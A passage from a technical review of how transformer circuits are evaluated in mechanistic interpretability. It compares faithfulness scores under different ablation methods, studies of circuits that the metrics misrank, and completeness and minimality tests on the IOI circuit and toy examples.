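The late curve scores better on CPR and CMD but worse on CRS. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were promoting their own method, but on the benchmark's tasks, MAttr's circuits scored higher than theirs for faithfulness under CRS. However, the cap makes CRS ignore overshoot, so it cannot detect a missing suppressor. As a result, Methods 1 and 3 tie at 0.94 in the ten-component example, with Method 2 at 0.77.

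### Averaging over prompts

A task has many prompts, so the researcher has to average over them. One way is to average m over the dataset and then compute a single ratio, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does. The other is to compute f for each prompt and average the results.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5, and the empty circuit has 0 on both. The dataset ratio is 4.1/4.1, or 1.00. The per-prompt ratios are 0.9 and 5.0, which average 2.95. The circuit is off by 0.4 on each prompt, but the second error counts forty times as much in that average because its denominator is forty times smaller.

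Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the published IOI circuit scored substantially higher when they averaged per-prompt scores, and that its scores on a few prompts were in the tens of thousands of percent. They regard this spread as a warning, because a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others may match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

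Wu and colleagues think the spread is mostly harmless. Even when they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, a few prompts had very poor scores. One subject-verb prompt was 0.27 away from perfect faithfulness with a 31-edge circuit, but around 80 away with a larger one. The extreme scores came mainly from prompts on which the full model showed almost no effect, so the denominator was close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

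They therefore recommend the dataset ratio, which gives such prompts little weight. It also matches discovery methods, which usually average each edge's score over all the prompts before choosing a circuit.

Their evidence explains the extreme scores but doesn't fully resolve the concern about averages. In the two-prompt example, the circuit is wrong on both prompts, but the errors cancel and the dataset ratio is 1.00. Averaging the absolute gap between the circuit and the model on each prompt, then dividing by the model's average effect, gives 0.4/2.05, or about 0.20. A small denominator on one prompt doesn't inflate this score, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

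### How far the published scores moved

Miller and colleagues were mainly interested in the ablation itself. They identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely they divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether they ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
- what they put in place of the original signal;
- whether they ablate at every token position or only at some;
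- whether they start from the normal prompt and destroy information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it;
- whether they intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Some seemingly technical differences change what the test measures. For example, if a researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's signals, the restored information can still travel along edges outside the circuit. Starting from the normal prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit prevents this.

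For IOI, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They used mean ablation on nodes and distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues later tested the same circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher, close to 150% on average |
| Resample instead of using the mean | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
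| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | higher |
| Average prompt by prompt | higher |
| Use only prompts that name the repeated person first | higher than with the other order |

The first row is the most awkward result for the published circuit because Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of edges, which makes edge ablation the right test of their claim. Ablating edges removes more of the model than ablating nodes, yet the score went up. The extra edges removed must have been suppressing the answer on balance, so this is another case of overshoot from missing suppressors.

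The Docstring circuit's scores rose with some changes of method and fell with others. The original analysts resampled nodes and found that the circuit gave the correct answer on 58% of prompts, about the same as the full model's 56%. When Miller and colleagues distinguished between token positions, the scores fell, which suggests that the model does important computation at positions outside the published circuit. When they ablated edges, the circuit scored far better with mean ablation than with resampling.

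Geng and colleagues also resampled edges, which may explain part of this circuit's poor result in their study. The circuit might have done considerably better with mean ablation.

Mean ablation isn't always the more lenient choice, however. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling to find Docstring circuits in newer models, then tested some of them with mean ablation. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but was still 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that stayed accurate when the ablation method changed generally contained most of the model's edges, probably because less of the model was left to ablate.

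A third circuit that Miller and colleagues tested shows how replacement values can push the model toward a particular answer. The task is to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with mean values, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement signals pointed to the other sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This doesn't refute the original analysts' claim, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

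### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. Their clearest evidence is the Tracr model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the model works just as well without the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge becomes essential.

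This explains why Conmy and colleagues found that their algorithm did poorly on compiled models with resampling. They searched with resampling but used the edges needed under zero ablation as the reference, so the search and the reference relied on different definitions of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling as the reference and made all three of the algorithms they tested work on edges. Each algorithm then recovered the reference perfectly.

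The same question arises for IOI, where every prompt calls for a name, so the information that a name should come next is constant across the dataset. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves it, so the circuit only has to select which of the two names to produce. Neither circuit is wrong, but they explain different behaviors. A mean over ordinary text would probably also remove the information, so "mean ablation" doesn't fully describe the test unless the dataset used to compute the mean is specified.

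The usual response is to use one ablation convention for every method. Mueller and colleagues accept that the replacement input largely defines the task, so they pair every prompt in the benchmark with a fixed corrupted version. Every method is then scored on the same task, and a difference between two scores cannot come from one researcher having used a gentler ablation. *Circuit Condensation* also uses one kind of ablation in all of its comparisons.

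Using the same ablation convention for every method makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't make the convention correct, and it still gives some methods an advantage. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered by resampling did better on the benchmark than circuits discovered with mean ablation or with Li and Janson's least damaging constant. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also tests circuits by resampling. A ranking of methods under one ablation may therefore not hold under another.

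Some researchers now check whether their results depend on the choice of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation after using zero ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps the same sets of attention heads and measures how much the reported effect changes with the type of ablation. A result that holds under several ablations is less likely to be an artifact of the one the researcher chose, though neither check can show which ablation is right.

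## When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

Using the same ablation convention for every circuit makes their scores comparable, but the scores are only useful if better circuits score higher. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits. In many pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

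### Defining a misranking

Each circuit has a faithfulness score, F, and an agreement score, Q. F is the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Q is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's or, for Greater-Than, that give a later year. Each of these prompts is run three times, with replacement signals from a different prompt each time, and Q averages the results. Geng and colleagues also used Q to check the reference circuits.

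The researchers calculated F with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn, but always used resampling for Q. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, F misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

The loss from trusting F is then Q(B) − Q(W), in percentage points. Misranking rates count ties as not misranked, and average losses cover only the misranked pairs. The two circuits in a pair have the same size, because a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the behavior.

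### Randomly edited circuits

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits without a search algorithm, by replacing part of a reference circuit with randomly chosen components from outside it. They used the reference circuits for fourteen tasks, four with published circuits in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench. For each reference, they made 30 versions at each of several levels of replacement, from a single component up to 75% of the circuit. For IOI this gave 180 circuits, or 16,110 pairs.

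The table shows the share of pairs of edited circuits that F misranked, with the average loss in brackets.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.46) | 12.7% (3.63) | 18.6% (5.46) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.01) | 20.2% (15.70) | 33.8% (25.48) |

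On Greater-Than with zero ablation, F did slightly worse than a coin flip, which would misrank at most half the pairs. On InterpBench, its misranking rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling and reached 70.2% with zero ablation. On one InterpBench task, F with zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the reference and an edited version, with an average loss of 61 points.

Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the IOI reference and its edited versions, it misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

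The losses were very uneven. With resampling, the median loss on the four pretrained-model tasks was 1 point, and 333 of the 2,879 misrankings led to a loss of at least 5 points. With zero ablation, the median was about 14 points, and nearly two-thirds of the misrankings led to a loss of at least 5.

### Circuits from search algorithms

Random edits produce some circuits that no researcher would consider, so the second experiment used circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP. Each method ran 30 times per task with different discovery prompts, and every circuit had the same size as the reference. The next table covers pairs of circuits from the same method on the four pretrained-model tasks.

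| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

With resampling, F misranked these pairs more often than the edited ones, but the losses were mostly smaller. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 misrankings led to a loss of 5 points or more. This is to be expected when the candidates are all fairly good and close together.

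Using a different measure of faithfulness did not solve the problem. With resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs and probability difference 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. But the measures often misranked different pairs. When the researchers compared EAP-IG's IOI circuits with the reference under resampling, KL divergence misranked 23 of 30 pairs and logit difference misranked 4. With zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 4 and logit difference 23. Requiring all three measures to agree doesn't guarantee the right choice either, since all three scored the worse circuit as more faithful in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

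### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes some of the inputs to a circuit's components, so a circuit may score well because its components still work with the replacement inputs, even if another circuit is closer to what the model normally does.

Suppose a head needs a signal that is the same on every prompt, and the circuit leaves out the component that sends it. As with the position signal in the Tracr model, resampling that component does no harm, but zero-ablating it makes the head fail. Under zero ablation, a second circuit with a less accurate head that doesn't need the signal could then score higher.

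To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. They left the circuits unchanged but restored part of the normal context by giving some connections outside the circuits the signals they carry when the intact model processes the same prompt. They first restored the excluded inputs of 80% of the receiving components, then of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten random attempts at each level. They counted a repair only if the same set of connections corrected the ranking on both the validation and test prompts.

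This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that F had misranked with resampling. In 60 cases a repair succeeded at the 5% level, and the median repair at that level restored the inputs of one component through 17 connections. A small change in context can therefore determine which of two circuits looks more faithful.

The 96% figure applies only to the selected cases. Each pair had a loss of at least 0.5 points, and F had to misrank it on both sets of prompts, which excluded many near-ties. Geng and colleagues fixed the list before looking for repairs, so they didn't choose pairs for being easy to repair.

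A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group, so it did not measure how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. Each pair had up to 50 attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of reversing a ranking, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. The attempts were not independent, because later ones often started from an earlier success, but the calculation shows why a high success rate is hard to interpret on its own. The test prompts rule out repairs that worked only on the validation prompts, but they don't replace a control group.

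### Is Q the right standard?

All these results depend on counting the circuit with the higher Q as better. Geng and colleagues chose Q because a circuit should reproduce the model's behavior on unseen prompts, and because Q does not penalize a circuit for differing from the reference. They also note that nearly all the reference circuits score highly, and that Q generally falls as more of the reference is replaced with random components. For IOI, Q dropped from 99% to about 48% when they replaced three-quarters of the circuit.

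Q does not always fall that far. On one InterpBench task, replacing three-quarters of the reference lowered Q only from 97.33% to 90.19%, so a circuit can lose most of the known mechanism and still have a high Q.

Q is also an ablation-based score, so when F uses resampling as Q does, both test the circuit in the same kind of altered context. Context distortion alone then can't explain why they disagree, and at least part of the disagreement must come from differences in the prompts and the measure. The repair test changed the context for F but did not recalculate Q.

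A small example shows how the measure alone can cause a misranking. Suppose there are two prompts and two possible answers. The table gives the probability of "Mary".

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average KL divergence | Answers matching the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| First circuit | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.101 | 2 of 2 |
| Second circuit | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.002 | 1 of 2 |

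The second circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's, but a tiny error on the second prompt changes its answer. The second circuit scores better on KL divergence, and the first scores better on Q. Someone who wants to understand how confident the model is could reasonably choose the second. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree, and say what matters is whether the resulting losses are large.

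With resampling, most of the misrankings are small. On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so one answer changes Q by 0.33 points and the median loss of 0.67 points amounts to two answers. The study set no minimum gap when it counted misrankings, and another 100 test prompts might reverse the order of many of these pairs.

The losses with zero ablation are too large for that, but here F uses zero ablation while Q uses resampling, and Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. The 53.4% for Greater-Than shows that the two conventions rank circuits very differently, but not that resampling is the correct one. A Q based on zero ablation might have made resampling look unreliable instead.

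These objections leave a narrower finding than the headline rates suggest. Even when both scores use the same ablation, faithfulness often fails to predict which of two good circuits will match more of the model's answers, but when it fails, the more faithful circuit usually trails by only around one point. The gap can be far larger if the two scores use different ablations.

### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

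A high Q can also hide a specific failure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a second study from largely the same group, measured agreement separately on prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. To agree with the model on a prompt it gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

The distinction matters for IOI because GPT-2 small rarely makes a mistake. It chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. On a test set of 100 such prompts, the model would make about one mistake.

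The study covered IOI, Docstring and six model-task combinations from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows some results for IOI and Docstring. Edge Pruning is another learned-mask method. Faithfulness here is the ratio based on logit difference.

| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
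| IOI, published | resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, published | mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

With mean ablation, the published IOI circuit has nearly perfect faithfulness but reproduces less than a sixth of the model's errors. Resampling makes its faithfulness much lower but more than doubles the number of errors it reproduces. The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits overshoot, probably because they lack suppressors. Circuits without suppressors would tend to give the right answer even where the model fails.

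Faithfulness and agreement with the model's answers rank the two Docstring circuits in opposite orders. The published circuit has almost perfect faithfulness, while the EAP-IG circuit scores only 0.651. But the model gets about 35% of these prompts wrong, and over all prompts the EAP-IG circuit matches about 67% of the model's answers, against 62.5% for the published circuit. The circuits differ in size, so this comparison is less clean than those in the first study.

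Zhang and colleagues considered several explanations for the missing errors, including that errors are too rare for a search to learn from. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the discovery prompts wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The benchmark's scores for these circuits were excellent, with a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05.

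Another possibility is that errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When each error was paired with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a similar margin, several of the gaps on the science questions shrank, but the published IOI circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search on IOI raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

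Adding components to the published IOI circuit worked much better. The researchers searched for attention heads, each at a particular token position, that would restore the errors while losing few correct answers. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new test set, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit toward the wrong name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The repair test for context distortion had no such controls.

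Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence. Changing "gave a bone to" to "gave a snack to" only in the input to the added heads restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors. The added heads pass this information to the S-inhibition heads, which suppress a name and were already in the published circuit. That circuit lacked the inputs that sometimes make these heads suppress the wrong name.

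The improvement would barely show in overall agreement. Out of 26,000 prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net change of about 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails therefore needs agreement on errors reported separately. Zhang and colleagues consider this agreement necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit could produce the same wrong answer for a different reason.

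### Would the ranking survive a rerun?

The circuits discussed so far have been fixed, but a discovery method may return a different circuit each time it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines this by running EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

They varied the data in three ways. They bootstrapped the original dataset 100 times, each time drawing prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset was as large as the original. They also generated entirely new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Overlap is measured as it was for the Pythia circuits, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

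| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error | Overlap on shared tests | Circuit error on shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The first two columns of numbers are the published averages. They aren't fully comparable because the paraphrasing average leaves out the subject-verb task, on which the Llama models had very high errors. The last two columns average only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover. On those five, new datasets and paraphrasing give almost the same circuit error, but the bootstrap still gives much less stable circuits. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

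Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), but their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so circuit error gives almost no reason to prefer either one.

Many of these circuits were so small that a single edge could change the overlap considerably, and some were poor explanations. In the comparison of settings, the instruction-tuned Llama model's circuits for IOI had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. GPT-2 small is a better test on IOI, where its circuits had an average bootstrap overlap of 0.67 and an error of 0.11.

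The variation begins with the scores of individual edges. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A method that averages these scores and applies a cutoff can easily include an edge in one run and drop it in the next.

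A ranking of methods depends on performance, which varied less than the edges did. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the standard deviation of the circuit error was about 2.7 percentage points across bootstrap runs. If two methods varied by that much independently, the difference between a single run of each would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so a lead of one or two points could easily reverse. With new datasets, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, so a lead of several points would probably hold.

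Wu and colleagues tried to make the search itself more stable with CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG. CEAP weights the gradient at each step between the two prompts by how far the edge's signal moves during that step, whereas EAP-IG weights all gradients equally. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. The two methods can therefore rank differently on stability and faithfulness. A useless method can also be stable, since one that returned the same circuit for every task would have perfect overlap.

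Some of the variation comes from the model. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them, corresponding to different sentence templates. They tested the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". On this second prompt, the full model favored the expected verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the circuit from the first prompt favored the opposite form by 0.22.

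Using more prompts would reduce random variation but not the variation between templates. An average over several templates can combine different circuits, and the result depends on how many prompts come from each template. Wu and colleagues warn that benchmarks that ignore templates can be inconclusive, so a ranking of methods needs testing on each template separately as well as on repeated samples.

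## Completeness and minimality: nothing missing and nothing extra

Faithfulness tests a circuit with the rest of the model switched off, so it cannot show whether the rest could also produce the behavior, or whether the circuit has parts it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues added completeness and minimality to test for these when they published the IOI circuit. Researchers now mostly use versions of both that take less compute, and these don't always agree with the originals.

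### The original definitions

Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that includes only one leaves out half of the mechanism.

To detect the omission, they remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and check whether the two still perform alike. Let F(C) be the average logit difference with only the circuit C left, M the full model, and C \ K the circuit without the components in K. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its components, the incompleteness score

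|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. In the parallel example, K can be the entire known circuit. Removing it leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model still has its other circuit and performs as well as before.

A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is some set K of other components in the circuit for which the minimality score

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The component has to make a difference, but it may do so only after K has gone. Without that allowance, an explanation containing both parallel circuits would fail, because removing part of one changes nothing while the other still works.

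Completeness is much harder to establish than minimality because it must hold for every subset K, while one good K is enough to justify keeping a component. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so a search that finds no bad subset may have missed one.

### How the IOI circuit did

Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small incompleteness scores. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the score, they found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

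The researchers had already found one kind of missing component during the analysis. When they ablated all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They added the eight strongest of these backup name movers to the circuit.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads leaves out the backups and the suppressors, among others, yet looks at least as good on faithfulness alone. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so faithfulness would not have led to the larger circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But the one-head-at-a-time search found similarly bad sets for both circuits, so the larger one is more complete only on the milder tests.

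All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the bar was low, since each head only had to change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K. Removing one of the duplicate-token heads cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 when two similar heads had already been removed. Removing one of the backup heads changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and suppressors had been removed.

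### The cheaper versions

Searching over subsets is slow, so most recent work ablates the whole circuit once and measures how much of the behavior is left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines completeness as

c = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

This measure uses the same baseline and denominator as faithfulness, but the best score is 0. Apart from the scaling and the sign, it is Wang and colleagues' test with a single K, the entire circuit. Some researchers reverse the scale. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a completeness of 0.998 to circuits whose removal leaves the model with 0.44% accuracy, so 1 is best on their scale.

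The usual proxy for minimality is size, measured as either the number of components in the circuit or the smallest number needed to reach a chosen level of faithfulness.

The table below shows how the three methods' top-three circuits score in the ten-component model, whose output is max(A, B) + C + N. The last column gives the largest incompleteness score over all choices of K.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Behavior left, c (0 is best) | Largest incompleteness score |
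|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1: A, C, N | 1.00 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Method 2: A, B, N | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Method 3: A, C, B | 1.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Reference: A, B, C, N | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Method 1's circuit is perfectly faithful but also the least complete. Ablating it removes the main path, but the backup B takes over and the output is still 6. Ablating Method 3's circuit leaves only the suppressor, which pushes the output to −2, below the empty circuit's output.

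For Methods 2 and 3, faithfulness and c add up to exactly 1. This always happens when the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model add together, because ablating the circuit then removes exactly what it supplies alone. In that case, completeness adds no information beyond faithfulness. Method 1's scores add up to 1.75, and the extra 0.75 is the part of the behavior that both the circuit and the rest of the model can supply. The sum can also fall below 1. If a behavior needs two components in sequence and the circuit contains only one, neither the circuit nor the rest of the model can produce the behavior alone, so both scores are 0.

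Minimality does not separate the three circuits. In Method 2's circuit, removing A alone changes nothing, since B keeps the output at 4. But once B is removed, removing A lowers the output from 4 to −2, so A passes the original test, as does every other component in the table. Scoring by size also ranks the three circuits equally, but it ranks them all above the reference. A search for the smallest perfectly faithful circuit would return three components and leave out either A or B, so its explanation would be incomplete by design.

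### What a single ablation can miss

Ablating the whole circuit can hide a backup that depends on it. Suppose B worked only with a signal from C. Ablating {A, C, N} would then disable B too, leaving an output of 0 and an apparently perfect c. Wang and colleagues' test would still detect the gap, because removing only A leaves the circuit with an output of 2 and the full model with 8. The backups in IOI may well have this kind of dependence, since heads that do the name movers' job probably need some of the same inputs.

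A low c can also come from ablating a bottleneck. If every path to the answer runs through one component, ablating a circuit made up of only that component gives a c of 0, even though the circuit lacks everything else the model uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in Pythia models, and in the largest model, two circuits typically shared only a little over half of their edges, yet ablating either one reduced accuracy to almost nothing. The score measures whether the model needs the circuit, which is a weaker property than the circuit containing everything the model uses.

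*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by searching for a backup after the ablation. Its authors removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. In all four models, the best circuit they found had a faithfulness near zero. This is evidence against a compact backup, so redundancy is not equally important in every task. But the authors note that a backup might be spread over many edges or need a different search. Because they removed the entire circuit, they would also have missed a backup that relied on part of it.

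### Where faithfulness and completeness separate

Sometimes the two scores improve together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B achieve nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness for subject-verb agreement on prompts that the search had not used.

Faithfulness and completeness diverge much more for the circuits in *Sparse Transformer*. These circuits come from a five-layer model trained so that only eight neurons per MLP layer are active at a time. The search added neurons one by one, up to 50. Faithfulness is the probability that the circuit alone gives to the expected next word, divided by the probability that the full model gives to it. Completeness is the same ratio for the model without the circuit, so a lower score is better. At 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11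 had a completeness of 0.2 or lower.

| Expected word | Neurons needed for faithfulness of 0.95 | Completeness at that size | Neurons needed for completeness of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 | more than 50 |
| read | 10 | 0.596 | more than 50 |
| tall | 8 | 0.534 | 20 |
| better | 10 | 0.044 | 9 |
| table | 19 | 0.008 | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 0.009 | 3 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but ablating them leaves about 90% of the word's probability. For "cry", ablating three neurons removes most of the probability, but reproducing it takes 15 neurons.

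The paper concludes that faithfulness generally levels off before completeness. But the circuit reached the faithfulness threshold first on only six prompts and the completeness threshold first on nine, with one tie. The completeness threshold of 0.2 is looser, though, because it is further from a perfect score than the faithfulness threshold of 0.95.

The paper attributes cases like "mirror" to redundant pathways, which may be right, but a ratio of probabilities can give the same result without any redundancy. Suppose there are two possible words and the model's logit difference is 7, split evenly between the circuit and the rest of the model. The full model gives the right word a probability of 99.9%, and each half alone still gives it 97.1%. Faithfulness and completeness would both be about 0.97 because the probability saturates, even though the two contributions simply add. The model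 gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, so saturation could explain its scores. It explains "read" less well, because the model gives that word a probability of 88.8%. Measuring both scores with the logit difference would help to tell redundancy from saturation.

### Finding the missing backups

Importance scores measured on the intact model often miss backups, because ablating a dormant backup has as little effect as ablating an idle component.

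Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure each head's effect before and after removing a chosen set of main components, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the ten-component model, ablating B has no effect while A is present, but cuts the output by 6 once A is removed. Ablating C cuts the output by 4 in both cases, so its increase is 0 even though C was important all along.

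In a test of the method on the IOI backups, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to the output rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method's ranking separated the eight published backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, whereas the best score measured only on the intact model reached 0.665. However, someone must first specify the main components.

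Gong and colleagues also mention a different approach by Chen and colleagues (2025), which combines removing signals from a normal run with restoring them in a corrupted one. Restoring signals can reveal redundant paths that removal misses. For example, restoring either A or B to an empty circuit raises the output from 0 to 6.

To score the completed circuits, Gong and colleagues changed Wang and colleagues' test slightly. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the model, then compared how far each one's logit difference fell. In their forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván object that the original criterion includes faithfulness as a special case. When K is empty, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap, so a circuit can count as incomplete only because it is unfaithful. Comparing the falls avoids this problem by subtracting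 any gap that existed before the name movers were removed.

| IOI circuit | Incompleteness (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Main circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| Main circuit plus eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Published circuit | 0.30 |
| Main circuit plus the eight heads whose effects grew most | 0.24 |
| Main circuit plus the eight heads with the largest effects after removal | 0.18 |

The last row has the best score, but its heads match the published backups poorly. Gong and colleagues ablated each set of eight heads together with the name movers, and compared the damage with that from ablating the name movers and the published backups. The logit difference was off by 1.71 for the heads in the last row, 0.99 for those whose effects grew most, and 1.24 for random heads. Adding generally powerful heads can therefore make the circuit respond like the model, even if they aren't the heads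 that take over from the name movers. The heads whose effects grew most weren't a close match on logit difference either, but the model's full set of predictions was clearly closer with them than with random heads (a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47).

Whether an explanation should have to include backup components depends on its purpose, and Niels and Iván think there are arguments on both sides. A dormant backup contributes little to the answer on ordinary prompts, so leaving it out gives a simpler account of what normally happens. But someone who plans to intervene on the model needs to know about it.

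### Small circuits and unnecessary parts

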